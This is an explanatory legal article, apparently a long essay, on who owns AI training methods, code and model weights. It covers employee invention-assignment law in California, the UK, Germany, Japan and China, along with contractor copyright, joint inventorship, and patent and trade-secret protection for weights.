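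Ben has no stipend, and his free weekends seem much more like his own time than the time Core spent on his doctorate. But he should be careful about accepting tuition, research grants or cloud credits from his employer. Graves warns that a company might also claim employees who answer messages at all hours are always on its time. As of 2018, no court seemed to have decided whether that argument could defeat a law like section 2870.

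Core's case also suggests that an employee can lose the rights to a side project even if the employer doesn't claim the project. Nokia, which wasn't a party to Core's employment contract, used the contract to defeat his company, although TRW wasn't suing for the patent. If Ben patented his method and sued a rival AI laboratory, the rival could argue that his employer owned the patent, even if the employer had never asked for it. A manager's assurance might not protect him either. Graves notes that some courts have let employers go back on a spoken disclaimer because they already owned the invention when they made the disclaimer.

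TRW's agreement followed the original text of section 2870, which could have helped Ben. Legislative Intent Service's *Labor Code Section 2870* (2023) reproduces that text. It protected an invention made in the employee's own time, without the employer's resources, if the invention did not relate to the business "or" did not result from the employee's work. The trial judge in Core's case read TRW's clause literally, so meeting either condition was enough. Under such a contract, Ben might keep a training method that related to the company's business but did not result from his work there. The current statute would not give him that right, and even under the older version, the court in Cubic v. Marty ruled for the employer solely because the invention related to its business.

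### How Google applies its agreement

Google is an example of how a large AI company uses these rights. *Creating*, part of its published guidance to employees on releasing code, says the company "generally owns the IP rights to any development done during your employment". The agreement employees sign is narrower, and generally covers work that relates to Google's business or uses its confidential information, according to Business Insider's *Google can claim rights over code that its employees write*. But the article also quotes internal guidance that Google's interests are so varied that the agreement likely covers any personal project.

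Most employees who want to share a side project release it as open source, with permission from Google. Google's *Releasing Code* estimates that approval usually takes less than a week. Anybody can then use the code under its licence, but Google keeps the copyright. An employee who wants to own the copyright, perhaps to start a business, must apply to the Invention Assignment Review Committee, which can waive Google's claim.

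Some former employees found the committee slow or hard to understand. Hector Martin asked to keep two projects, one for running Linux on the PlayStation 3 and one for connecting iPhones to computers. He told Business Insider that the committee approved the first and rejected the second without explanation, although he was the project's original author. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, had run an open-source project called Elemental for years before he joined Google. The committee took a year to decide that he could keep the copyright, while Google kept the right to patent the work. By then he had stopped maintaining it. "It honestly killed the project," he said. Jonathan Cross wanted to make small contributions to many security projects but gave up because he would have had to seek permission repeatedly.

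Google replied that it wants to support personal projects that create no conflict of interest, and that it set up the committee to give up rights it doesn't need. Three complaints are too few to show how often the committee refuses, but they do show that an employee may wait months for an answer. Poulson also had to explain why his code did not compete with Google's business. Ben would struggle to argue that about a better way to train AI models, so an AI company would have a strong reason to refuse him.

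Martin later decided that he could ignore the process if he used his own equipment, worked outside business hours and avoided anything that resulted from his job. That would satisfy three of the four conditions in section 2870. He would still have had to show that his projects did not relate to Google's business.

### When the code and the method have different owners

Ben may have a better claim to his code than to the method it carries out. Graves points out that courts use different tests to decide who owns an employee's copyrights and inventions. For copyright, they look at the employee's job, the time and place of the work, and the employee's motives. In principle the employer must win on all three, though courts give less weight to time and place. To claim an invention, the employer needs only one of the connections in section 2870, and the employee's job and motives don't matter. Graves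 found that employees won about half of the copyright disputes he surveyed.

In 2004, a federal court in Iowa held that a truck driver at a poultry company owned the copyright in order-entry software he had written at home. He had taught himself to program and had licensed the software to other businesses before adapting it for his employer. The court reasoned that the company hadn't hired him to write software and that he hadn't written it for the company's benefit. Graves thinks the company might have done better if the court had looked more closely at the driver's invention agreement, since software for taking the company's orders surely related to its business.

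Under the two tests, the employee can therefore own the copyright in a piece of code while the employer owns the trade secret in it. Graves argues that copyright should prevail, and he relies on Avtec v. Peiffer (1994). Peiffer's job included simulating satellite orbits, and in his own time he wrote a program that did so. His employer used the program in its marketing, and he later licensed it to someone else. The trial court found that he owned the copyright but that the employer had a trade secret in the same program. A federal appeals court sent the case back, because nobody can keep something secret if another person has the right to publish it. It later upheld a finding that Peiffer owned the copyright and that the trade secret claim failed.

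If Graves is right, and Ben owns the copyright in his training code, he could publish it. His employer could then no longer keep the method secret from competitors. The employer could still claim the patent rights, because copyright doesn't cover methods, but it would have to file quickly. An inventor's own publication starts a one-year filing deadline in the United States, and in many other countries it prevents a patent.

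This argument depends on the contract, however. Graves treats invention agreements as transferring trade secrets and patentable inventions, with copyright left to the work-made-for-hire rule, but many agreements also cover copyright. Bryant's contract with Mattel assigned copyrights in his inventions, and Kozinski told the trial court to consider whether it covered works made outside the scope of his job. xAI's agreement includes software and the intellectual property rights in it. If Ben signed something similar, the company could argue that he had transferred the copyright in writing even though the code was not a work made for hire, which would remove the conflict. Ben would have a stronger position if his contract covered only inventions.

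### Four versions of Ben's project

Suppose first that Ben works only at weekends, rents his own computers and learns everything he needs from published papers. He meets the conditions about time and equipment, and if nothing in the method came from his job, he meets the last condition too. He still loses the method because it relates to the company's business, and if his agreement says "hereby assign", the patent rights pass to the company automatically. He has a reasonable claim to the copyright in his code, because the company hired him to maintain serving code and he wrote the training code for himself. The company's lawyers would reply that both tasks consist of writing AI software.

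Ben's claim to the code would be weaker if he wrote some of it on a company laptop. Section 2870 protects only inventions made without the employer's equipment, so an employee who uses that equipment can lose even an invention unrelated to the company's business. Many companies let staff use company laptops for personal purposes, and by 2018 Graves had found no decision on whether that makes a difference. The same problem could arise if Ben used an AI coding assistant that his employer paid for. Using the laptop would change little else for Ben, because the company could already claim the method. The rule is more dangerous for a colleague with an unrelated project, who could otherwise have kept it.

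Ben's position is worst if he uses an unpublished method that he learned at work. He fails the condition about trade secrets, and the company could sue him for misusing them. Owning the copyright in his code wouldn't entitle him to publish the company's secret inside it. Graves assumes that the employee took nothing confidential. Rewriting the code later might not help Ben either, because the test is how he developed the invention. Even knowing which experiments had failed could count against him, if that knowledge was secret and saved him months of work.

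In the last version, Ben began the project before the company hired him. Graves reports that courts have generally refused to enforce contracts that claim inventions made before the job began. Ben will want to improve his invention after he starts, but the company can claim the improvements if they relate to its business, even though they build on something he owns. Google tells new employees that they may change the licence on an earlier personal project and accept other people's corrections, but that they need to go through its approval process before writing more code for the project themselves.

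The company could also claim an idea that Ben had before he joined but only made work afterwards, because he would be reducing it to practice during the job. He could reduce this risk by filing a full patent application before his first day and listing the invention in his agreement. The company would then find it hard to claim that version of the method, though it could still dispute who owns whatever he added at weekends.

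### Resigning first

Ben's safest course is to leave before he makes the invention. Richard Alleshouse, the engineer in Whitewater v. Alleshouse, consulted a lawyer about his contract in July 2012 and soon agreed to start a business with the lawyer. His last day at work was 3 August, and he began a notebook of product ideas the next day. In October the two men filed the first patent applications for their surfing attractions.

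Alleshouse's contract claimed inventions "suggested by" his old work or connected in any way with the company's business, with no time limit. The company defended this clause by arguing that section 2870 allows employers to claim related inventions. In *Whitewater West Industries v. Alleshouse* (2020), the Federal Circuit struck the clause down as a restraint on his trade. Judge Taranto wrote that the section lets employers claim related inventions only as an exception to a rule protecting employees, and that the rule doesn't clearly apply to inventions made after the job ends. No state appeals court had ruled on the point, so he was predicting how California's highest court would decide.

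The company had warned that dishonest employees would hold back their best ideas until they left. Taranto replied that employers have other protections, including an employee's duties of loyalty and disclosure. The law firm Hunton adds that companies can still claim related inventions that employees conceive while working there.

Both sides in the case accepted that Alleshouse had conceived his inventions after leaving and had used no confidential information. Ben would need to be in the same position. If he already had the complete method in mind when he resigned, it would belong to the company. If he had only a hunch that a cheaper way of training was possible, he could resign and develop the method for himself, as long as he used none of the company's confidential information. But he would have to give up his salary before he knew whether the idea worked.

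## Contractors, and employees outside the United States

Chloe, the self-employed engineer, starts in a stronger position than Ana or Ben. American law gives her the copyright in the training code she writes and any patent rights in what she invents, and the company acquires these only if she signs a document. If the company forgets to get her signature, she could co-own a patent on part of its AGI, although she would almost certainly not own the AGI.

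Employees in some other countries also have rights that Ana lacks. British, German, Japanese and Chinese law can all entitle an employee to extra pay for an invention that belongs to her employer.

### When a contractor owns her code

The leading American case arose from a statue of a homeless family on a steam grate. In 1985 the Community for Creative Non-Violence (CCNV), a Washington organisation that worked to end homelessness, asked the Baltimore sculptor James Earl Reid to make it. Reid offered his labour free, and CCNV agreed to pay up to $15,000 for everything else. They signed nothing and never discussed copyright. The next year they disagreed over whether the statue could survive a fund-raising tour, and each side registered the copyright as its own.

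In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), CCNV argued that it was in effect Reid's employer because it had thought of the statue and directed the work. For example, it had insisted on a shopping cart instead of suitcases for the family's belongings. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. It reasoned that if close supervision decided ownership, neither side would know who owned a work until late in the process, but both need to know by the time they agree on a price.

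The Court instead asked whether Reid was an employee in the ordinary legal sense. That depends on the hirer's right to control how the person works, and on a list of other factors:

- the skill the work requires, who supplies the tools, and where the person works
- how long the relationship lasts, and whether the hirer can assign further projects
- who decides the working hours, and who hires and pays any assistants
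- how the hirer pays, whether it provides benefits, and how it treats the person for tax
- whether the hirer is in business, and whether the work is part of that business

No single factor is decisive. Reid was a contractor because he had his own tools and studio, worked for less than two months and chose his own hours, and because CCNV gave him no benefits and paid no payroll taxes for him.

Chloe probably is too, since she has several clients and the company pays her under a contract for services. The company could point out that writing training code is its regular business, and that she has to use its chips because the data can't leave its premises. A similar argument failed in Aymes v. Bonelli (1992), where a programmer had written software for a chain of swimming pool shops, mostly in its office and on its computers. A federal appeals court gave great weight to the chain's having provided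 no benefits and withheld no taxes. A company that pays Chloe as a self-employed contractor would have similar difficulty claiming her copyright as her employer.

A company can also own a contractor's work from the start if the work belongs to one of nine categories and both sides sign a document calling it a work made for hire. The categories are contributions to collective works, parts of films and other audiovisual works, translations, supplementary works such as forewords, compilations, instructional texts, tests, answer material for tests, and atlases. Software isn't among them. The company might argue that Chloe's code is a contribution to a collective work, but a careful company would not depend on that argument, so its contract would also say that she "hereby assigns" the copyright if the work turns out not to be made for hire.

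The difference between the two matters after 35 years. If Chloe assigned her copyright in December 2026, section 203 of the Copyright Act would let her cancel the assignment during the five years starting in December 2061, if she gave two to ten years' notice. She can't waive this right in advance. She would regain only her American rights, and the company could keep using software it had already derived from her code. Few AI companies will worry about who controls their 2026 training code in 2061, though the right can be valuable to a songwriter.

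Under California's Labor Code, a company that commissions work with a made-for-hire clause becomes the contractor's employer for workers' compensation insurance. To avoid this, some companies rely on an assignment alone and accept the 35-year rule.

If Chloe signed nothing, the company could still use the work it paid for. In Asset Marketing Systems v. Gagnon (2008), a contractor who had written programs for a marketing firm tried to stop the firm from using them. The federal appeals court that covers California held that he had given the firm an unlimited and irrevocable licence by writing the programs at its request, delivering them for its use and accepting payment. A licence like this is not exclusive, so Chloe could also sell her code to a rival, unless it contained the company's secrets.

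### Agency staff and data workers

Technology companies also get workers from staffing agencies. In *Declaration of Chris Baker in Support of Correa's Motion to Vacate Judgment*, Baker (2019), a lawyer who sued Google and the agency Adecco over their confidentiality rules, calls Adecco Google's largest supplier of temporary labour. Between February 2016 and March 2017, 2,256 Adecco workers had to sign Google's non-disclosure agreement for temporary staff.

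A promise to keep secrets does not transfer ownership of a worker's output. An agency worker's rights usually have to pass from her to the agency and then from the agency to the client, so the client depends on two contracts. If the agency is her employer, it is the first owner of the copyright in her work. But it might not own her inventions unless she assigned them, and it can't pass on rights it never received. The client can avoid this problem by having her sign an assignment directly to the client.

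Data workers write or grade the examples that refine a model's behaviour, often through websites that treat them as self-employed. The terms of Amazon Mechanical Turk, one of the oldest such sites, classify a worker's output as a work made for hire for the customer and assign the customer any rights this doesn't cover. The made-for-hire label fits data work better than Chloe's code, because data workers may write test questions or translations, which are on the statutory list. Someone who only clicks on the better of two answers probably creates nothing that copyright protects.

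Even a data worker who kept her copyright would have no share in the AGI. She would own the answers she wrote, but because she supplied them for training, a court would probably find that she had licensed that use, as Gagnon had licensed his programs.

### Chloe's missing signature

The company sent Chloe a contract with a "hereby assign" clause, and nobody noticed that she never signed it. While writing the training code, she worked out one step of a new training method. Ana's team worked out the rest, and the company patented the method in the names of Ana and two colleagues.

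To claim a share of the patent, Chloe has to show that she was a joint inventor. Under the Federal Circuit's *Ethicon, Inc. v. United States Surgical Corporation* (1998), she must have helped to conceive the invention in at least one of the patent's claims. Turning Ana's complete idea into working code isn't enough, and neither is telling the team about techniques already well known in the field. She also needs clear and convincing evidence beyond her own word.

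Young Jae Choi, the technician in that case, proved it. InBae Yoon, a doctor who invented surgical devices, had asked him to help with several projects, including a safer instrument for puncturing the wall of the abdomen. Choi worked with him for about 18 months without pay. Yoon then patented the instrument as its sole inventor, without telling Choi, and gave Ethicon an exclusive licence. When Ethicon sued its competitor U.S. Surgical, U.S. Surgical found Choi and bought a licence from him for $300,000, plus up to $100,000 a year for ten years if it won. Choi's old sketches supported his account, and the trial judge found that Yoon had altered and backdated documents.

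Chloe's equivalent of the sketches would be dated messages and the record of changes to the code. The company holds most of these, so she might need a court order to see them.

If Chloe succeeds, section 262 of the patent statute lets her license the whole invention to the company's rivals, as Choi could. It also lets the company keep training its AGI with the method without paying her. Co-owners can agree on different terms, but Chloe and the company have no agreement.

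A co-owner has less power over past infringement. Patently-O (2014), a patent law blog, explains that if a rival had already been using the method illegally, Chloe could forgive what it owed her but not what it owed the company. But all co-owners must ordinarily join an infringement suit. Choi refused to join Ethicon's suit, so Ethicon lost even its claim for the years before he granted the licence.

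Chloe could block a suit by refusing to join it, even if she didn't side with the rival. In the Federal Circuit's *STC.UNM v. Intel Corporation* (2014), a patent-holding company linked to the University of New Mexico sued Intel over a patent it shared with Sandia, which runs a national laboratory. Sandia did not want to join the suit, and the court held that nobody could force it to, which ended the case.

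Judge Pauline Newman dissented in both cases. In Ethicon she argued that Choi should have no share in the claims he hadn't helped to invent. Congress had changed the law in 1984 so that large research teams could name all their inventors on one patent, and in her view it had not meant to give every assistant a share of the whole patent. The majority replied that the statute provides only for ownership of patents, not of individual claims. Newman's reading seems fairer to a team large enough to build an AGI, but the majority's is the law. It would be sensible for the company to buy Chloe's share, though she could ask a high price if a rival also wanted a licence.

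### Why Chloe would rarely get the weights

Chloe's share in the patent covers the training method, not the model the company trained with it. She didn't make the weights, and the company can keep them secret.

Her copyright wouldn't help much either. She would probably own only the code she wrote, which the company already has permission to use. She could claim to be a joint author of the whole training program, since the statute covers contributions that authors intend to merge into a single work. But in *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), the appeals court that covers California refused to treat a consultant on the film *Malcolm X* as a joint author, partly because he had no control over the film, and Chloe has no control over the company's software.

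The dispute over Reid's statue ended in a settlement with a similar division. CCNV kept the statue, and Reid kept the right to make three-dimensional copies. A judge later had to order CCNV to lend him the statue so that he could take a mould. Chloe might likewise persuade a court to give her a copy of her own code, but not a model that other people trained.

The company could also avoid a patent dispute by keeping the method secret. Chloe could then try to patent it herself, naming Ana's team as co-inventors, but she would have to publish a method she probably has a duty to keep confidential. That duty can exist without a signed contract if she knew the company had shared the information in confidence.

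She would have a better claim if the company had hired her to train the model on computers she rented herself. She would then have the files, and without a signed contract the company might struggle to prove that it owned all the rights in them. A large company is unlikely to train its most capable model this way.

### London staff and the Patents Act

Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, and the Patents Act 1977 governs who owns the inventions of its British staff. The employer owns an invention in two situations. In the first, the employee made it in the course of her normal or specially assigned duties, and those duties might reasonably be expected to lead to an invention. In the second, she made it in the course of her duties and had a special obligation to further the employer's interests, as directors and senior managers do. Every other invention belongs to the employee.

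According to the entry on *Section 42* in the UK Intellectual Property Office's guide to patent law, a contract term is unenforceable to the extent that it reduces an employee's rights in her future inventions, though her duty of confidentiality still applies. She can still sell an invention to her employer after she has made it.

Ana would be no better off in London, because her job is to improve the model and her employer expects inventions from it. Ben might be much better off there, because the British test depends mainly on his duties, whereas California lets his employer claim any invention related to its business. If he really only maintains serving code, a training method he devises at weekends could belong to him, even though his employer's business is training AI models.

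Ben's employer would answer that his duties had grown. The guide's entry on *Section 39* reports a Court of Appeal ruling that an employee's duties can change over time, so a court shouldn't rely only on the original contract. If Ben had spent the past year helping the training team, a judge might decide that training methods were now part of his job. Working at home would not then protect his claim to ownership. In Prosyscor v Netsweeper (2019), the employer owned an invention that fell squarely within the employee's duties, even though he had worked on it at home with his own equipment.

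These rules protect people who work mainly in the UK, wherever the patent is registered. They don't generally cover a colleague in California who works for the same group. They don't cover contractors either, so a British contractor like Chloe would own her inventions unless she assigned them. Bird & Bird's *Employee Invention Laws* (2025) says that British courts look at the actual working relationship as well as the contract when deciding whether someone is an employee.

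### Shanks v Unilever

A British employee whose invention belongs to her employer can claim a share of the benefit. Under Section 40 of the Act, the employer must have obtained a patent, and the invention or the patent must be of "outstanding benefit" to the employer, given the size and nature of its business. A court or the patent office must also think an award just.

Few inventors have won compensation under the Act. The first were Duncan Kelly and Kwok Wai Chiu, whose work at Amersham, later part of GE Healthcare, led to Myoview, a very profitable radioactive imaging agent. Bdaily's *Inventor Employee Compensation* (2009) reports that they won more than 30 years after Parliament passed the Act. The judge awarded Kelly £1 million and Chiu £500,000, together 3% of the benefit to their employer, which he put at £50 million.

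Ian Shanks won the second case. From 1982 to 1986 he worked for a Unilever research company, where he invented a way to test blood glucose. The research company sold the rights to its parent for £100. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Shanks v Unilever Plc and others* (2019), Unilever made a net gain of about £24.3 million from the patents. Shanks applied for compensation in 2006. The patent office official who heard the case thought the gain was not outstanding for a company as big as Unilever, and two lower courts also ruled against him.

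The Supreme Court reversed those decisions. It held that Shanks's employer was in the business of producing inventions for the rest of Unilever, so his patents should be compared with the same research company's other patents. Unilever's total sales of soap and food were mostly irrelevant. The court found that the benefit from his patents was outstanding and set his share at 5%, or about £1.2 million. An allowance for inflation, which the law firm Gowling WLG puts at an average of 2.8% a year, raised the award to £2 million. The ruling came 13 years after he applied for compensation.

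### What "outstanding benefit" could mean for an AGI

The Supreme Court's approach would help a London researcher whose patented method made an AGI possible. Her employer could not defeat her claim simply by showing that Google earns far more from advertising. If DeepMind carries out research for the whole group, as Unilever's research company did, the court would compare the group's gain from her patent with its gains from the laboratory's other patents. A patent essential to an AGI might easily stand out in that comparison.

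She would still have to connect the profits to her patent. That was fairly easy for Shanks, because much of Unilever's gain came from licence fees. An AGI would also depend on Google's chips, data and customers. The Supreme Court said that a court may consider whether a large company's sales force and reputation helped to produce the benefit. Google would probably also argue that the cost of building the AGI should reduce the net gain.

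The award could still be large. If an AGI brought Google a net gain of £10 billion and a court attributed a tenth of that to one patented method, a 5% share of that tenth would be £50 million, or £10 million each for five inventors who contributed equally. A highly paid researcher might get a lower percentage, because a court must consider salary, colleagues' efforts and the employer's own contribution, according to Bird & Bird.

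An employee could receive no compensation under section 40 if her employer keeps her invention secret instead of patenting it. In the High Court's *David Parsons v Convatec Limited* (2024), a pending claim by a chemist against a maker of wound dressings, both sides accepted that section 40 does not cover an invention without a patent. This rule gives AI companies another reason to keep their training methods secret.

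The Parsons case may also settle how the law treats a product that uses many inventions. Parsons relies on seven families of patents, and Convatec denies that he can add their benefits together if none is outstanding alone. 11 South Square's *Parsons v Convatec Limited [2026] EWHC 98 (Pat)*, a summary from the barristers' chambers that represented Convatec, calls the point novel. The judge left it for the trial. If Convatec is right, a researcher who made ten useful improvements to an AGI might receive nothing, while a colleague with one decisive patent could receive a large payment.

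In the High Court case *David Parsons v Convatec Limited* (2026), Parsons is asking for 10% to 15% of the sales of certain products, which Convatec says could amount to £366 million. He had insurance of about £664,000 against having to pay Convatec's legal bills and said he needed more. The judge refused to treat his finances as a reason to cut Convatec's approved legal budget, although the court can consider them when it decides who pays at the end. According to EIP's *Unnamed inventors can benefit from s.40 employee compensation* (2023), an earlier ruling in the case held that an inventor can claim even if the patent doesn't name him, but that the court would not extend the deadline for a late claim without an explanation.

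### Germany, Japan and China

German law is more generous to the ordinary inventor. Under the Employee Inventions Act of 1957, an invention belongs to the employee first. If it arose from her job or rests largely on the company's experience, she must report it to the company. Since 2009, the company has acquired such inventions automatically unless it releases them within four months of her report. It then owes her reasonable compensation, even if it gains only a modest benefit from the invention. A contract can't take these rights away in advance.

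German companies usually calculate an employee's payment for an invention by multiplying the royalty they would have paid an outsider by a fraction that reflects the employee's job. A researcher whom the company paid to solve the problem gets a smaller fraction than a technician who solved it unasked. With sales of €1 billion, a royalty of 1% and a fraction of 15%, the employee would receive €1.5 million. But official guidelines allow the royalty to be reduced by up to 80% on very large sales, which could lower the payment to roughly €300,000.

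A German company can keep an invention secret instead of patenting it, but it must accept that the invention is patentable and still pay the employee who invented it. Ana could therefore be paid for a secret training method if she worked in Munich, but could get nothing for it if she worked in London. If Ben's method was unconnected with his work in Germany, he could keep it, but he would have to tell his employer and offer it a non-exclusive licence before exploiting the method himself.

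Japan changed its law after a series of large claims by inventors. The best known was by Shuji Nakamura, who developed a bright blue light-emitting diode (LED) at Nichia, a chemical company. Nichia paid him a bonus of 20,000 yen, less than $200, for a key patent. In 2004 the Tokyo District Court calculated that Nichia's exclusive rights were worth about 120.8 billion yen in profit and that he deserved half. It awarded him 20 billion yen, or nearly $190 million, because that was all he had asked for.

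Nichia appealed. The Tokyo High Court proposed settlement terms and put the inventor's contribution at about 5%. In January 2005 the two sides settled for about 844 million yen, roughly $8 million, covering all of Nakamura's inventions at Nichia. Nakamura, who later shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physics for the work, accepted reluctantly.

The two courts differed over how much credit an inventor deserves when a company pays for the research and builds the business. Nakamura had continued his work against the company's wishes, which supports the higher figure, but Nichia had taken the commercial risk and employed many other people who improved the product. The High Court's view would probably fit an AGI better, since building one would take far more money and many more inventors than the blue LED did.

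Since April 2016, a Japanese employer has been able to own employees' inventions from the start if it sets this out beforehand in contracts or work rules. It must still give the inventor money or another reasonable economic benefit, such as stock options. Courts largely respect a company's payment scheme if the company consulted employees properly, so another award like Nakamura's is less likely.

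In China, the employer owns an invention that an employee makes in carrying out its tasks or mainly with its resources, though the two can agree otherwise if the invention only used its resources. The former employer also owns inventions related to the old job that a person makes within a year of leaving. This rule would have applied to Alleshouse, the designer of surfing attractions. The company can set the inventor's reward by contract or in its rules. Otherwise, it owes at least 4,000 yuan (under $600) for a patented invention and, under the rules in force since 2024, at least 5% of the operating profit from its use each year for three to five years.

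| Country | First owner of an employee's invention | Can a contract change this in advance? | Extra pay required by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employee | Yes, within limits such as California's | None |
| United Kingdom | Employer, if the invention arose from the employee's duties | Not to the employee's disadvantage | A fair share, if a patented invention is of outstanding benefit |
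| Germany | Employee, with almost automatic transfer of job-related inventions | Not to the employee's disadvantage | Reasonable compensation for every invention the employer claims |
| Japan | Employee, or employer if its rules say so beforehand | Yes | Money or another reasonable benefit, usually under company rules |
| China | Employer, for job-related inventions | Partly | A reward and a share of profits, at default rates if nothing else is agreed |

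The payments in the last column are for inventions. None of these systems gives the inventor a share in the weights or a vote on how the company uses them.

### Pay by contract in the United States

Under American law, an employee's reward for an invention depends on her contract. Starting in 1970, Representative John Moss introduced bills to create a system like Germany's, but Congress never passed one. Ana therefore has no claim beyond her salary and whatever else the company promised her, however valuable the AGI turns out to be.

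Ana may still do better than her colleagues in London. Xuechen Li, the engineer whom xAI sued, sold about $7 million of the company's shares after less than 18 months there, while Shanks waited more than 30 years after his invention to receive £2 million. Shares also pay employees whose work the company keeps secret. But they reward employees for working at a successful company, so a colleague who had nothing to do with the AGI could make as much from the AGI as Ana. If she wants a payment tied to her own invention, she has to negotiate it, preferably before she signs the assignment.

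## Whether model weights and AI-written code can be owned

In her agreement, Ana "hereby assigns" everything she makes, but an assignment can transfer only rights that exist. The model weights and code are two of the most valuable parts of her company's AGI, and they may carry fewer rights than the agreement was written to transfer, because an automatic process produces the weights and AI now writes most of the new code at some leading companies. The law firm KJK warns that standard assignment language "has nothing to convey" when a work has no meaningful human author.

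Employees gain little if nobody owns a copyright in the weights. Ana wouldn't own one either, and the company would still have the files. The lack of copyright is a problem for the company when a copy reaches an outsider who never signed a contract, because the company then needs a right it can enforce without one.

### Copyright in the weights

American copyright requires a work to be original, meaning that someone created it independently and with at least a little creativity. The company would argue that Ana's team made many creative choices: which texts to include and in what proportions, how to design the model, which behaviour to reward and when to stop training. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make the trainers authors of the weights.

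The company could add that copyright can protect a work even if no one can read it. In Apple v. Franklin (1983), a federal appeals court held that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Copying a file of weights, like copying object code, reproduces it exactly.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, reject the comparison between model weights and object code. Object code is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas no person chose the billions of numbers in a model. Engineers set up a training process, which sets the numbers partly at random. The U.S. Copyright Office likens a person who prompts an image generator to a client giving instructions to an artist. Henderson and Lemley think engineers who train a model are in much the same position as that client, and perhaps even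 further from the result.

They also argue that weights are functional. Copyright excludes systems and methods of operation, and the weights exist to turn an input into an output. This objection would apply even if a court accepted Ana's team as authors.

The company might instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. In Feist v. Rural Telephone (1991), the Supreme Court said that a selection or arrangement of facts can be creative enough for copyright, although the telephone directory in that case was not. Henderson and Lemley doubt that most training sets are creative enough. Developers usually start from huge public collections of web pages and filter them automatically, and taking everything available involves little creative selection. Even a copyright in the collection might not cover the weights, because a trained model doesn't resemble the collection.

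The compilation argument is also awkward for a company that authors are suing over its training data. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), if weights contain a copy of a novel in the legal sense, creating the model infringes the novelist's copyright. So does downloading the weights to another server, even if the model never reproduces a sentence of the book. AI companies therefore tend to say that their models rarely store what they were trained on, but a company would have to say nearly the opposite to claim its weights as a compilation. American courts haven't decided whether weights can be infringing copies. A novelist who won on this point could claim damages and might ask a court to restrict the model, but she wouldn't become its owner.

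No American court had squarely recognised copyright in weights by mid-2026, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose American chapter comes from the law firm Sidley Austin. The guide describes such a copyright as unlikely. Meta came close to testing the question in March 2023, when it sent copyright notices to websites hosting copies of its Llama model's weights. Henderson and Lemley report that it gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

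The argument against copyright seems stronger, at least for weights produced directly by a large training run. A company would have a better claim to a small set of changes that a researcher designed by hand, but those would be a tiny part of an AGI.

### What a patent could cover

The company can't patent the weights themselves, which are numbers. American patents cover processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter. In Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging (2014), the Federal Circuit held that a bare collection of data is none of these.

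A company can apply for a patent on a training method, or on a system that uses a particular model architecture, provided the claim isn't just an abstract idea. Recentive v. Fox (2025) concerned patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television programmes. The Federal Circuit held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new field isn't patentable without an improvement to the machine learning itself, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

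Ana's method would probably fare better, since it changes how models learn. In Ex parte Desjardins (2025), a patent office panel withdrew an objection to a Google DeepMind application for a method of training a model on new tasks without worsening its performance on earlier ones. The panel told examiners to look for an improvement in how the computer works instead of dismissing AI claims as abstract. Courts can still cancel a granted patent, and Chambers warns that greater speed or efficiency alone won't satisfy them, so Ana's application would have to explain the technical change that makes training cheaper.

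It would also have to disclose enough for rivals to use the method. The patent office's appeal board rejected the claims in one AI application, Ex parte Allen, because the applicant had disclosed neither the algorithm nor how the system generated its scores. In Ex parte Kirti, the board accepted claims from an applicant who had identified the type of model, its training inputs and outputs, and how it was trained. An applicant doesn't have to hand over the training data, but the details it does have to disclose may be what an AI company most wants to hide.

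A patent on a training method may also be hard to enforce, because a rival can use the method inside its own data centre and release only the finished model. Companies therefore tend to patent selected improvements and keep the rest secret. *Whose AI Is It Anyway?* (Chiruvolu, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain and the EU have widened the scope for patents on AI tools, which may be prompting some companies to file more patents.

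AI could make patents harder to get. An invention can't be patented if it would be obvious to a hypothetical person of ordinary skill in the field who uses the field's usual tools. Chambers suggests that as AI becomes one of those tools, the results of routine AI-assisted searches may start to count as obvious.

### Why secrecy suits weights best

Trade secret law doesn't require a human author or inventor. It can protect a list of numbers, an abstract method or the knowledge that an experiment failed. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, which for model weights might include encryption, restricted access, and monitoring for attempts to extract the model. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers attribute the growing use of trade secret suits partly to the scarcity of other protection for AI.

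Secrecy ends if the company publishes the weights. Developers of open-weight models usually attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but Henderson and Lemley argue that these licences depend on a copyright that the developers probably don't have. The licence might still bind people who accepted it as a contract, but not those who got the weights from them. If Ana's company released its AGI this way, it could be very hard for the company to control how strangers used it.

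Even enforcing a copyright can require a company to give up some secrecy. To register a work before suing, the company must give the Copyright Office a copy, which the public can ask to see. Some applicants may submit only part of the work, but that part stops being secret, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles.

Independent discovery remains lawful, so another laboratory can train an equally capable model with its own weights. AI makes code easier to recreate independently. *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software's Thin Copyright Shield* (Jahner, 2026) quotes a lawyer who expects defendants to argue that the original code was never much of a secret because a chatbot can produce nearly identical code on request. Other lawyers told Jahner that pasting code into a public chatbot can undermine a company's claim to have kept it confidential. Ana's company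 can avoid that by using its own models on its own servers.

Lawful reverse engineering is harder to define for an AI model than for a machine. A competitor can pay for access to a model, ask it many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* notes that this resembles buying a product and taking it apart, which is legal. But distillation aims to capture what the model has learned, which may be the secret itself. The law firm Mayer Brown points to a precedent that treated automated data collection on a scale no human could match as an improper way to get information. A company could rely on that ruling against a competitor that sent the company's model millions of questions. The original weights would remain secret after distillation, but they would be worth less if a competitor's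 model could do the same work.

### Why authors and inventors must be human

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried and failed to obtain a copyright and patents for work that he said his machines had produced on their own.

Thaler v. Perlmutter began with Stephen Thaler's application to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, he named his Creativity Machine as its only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026, without comment.

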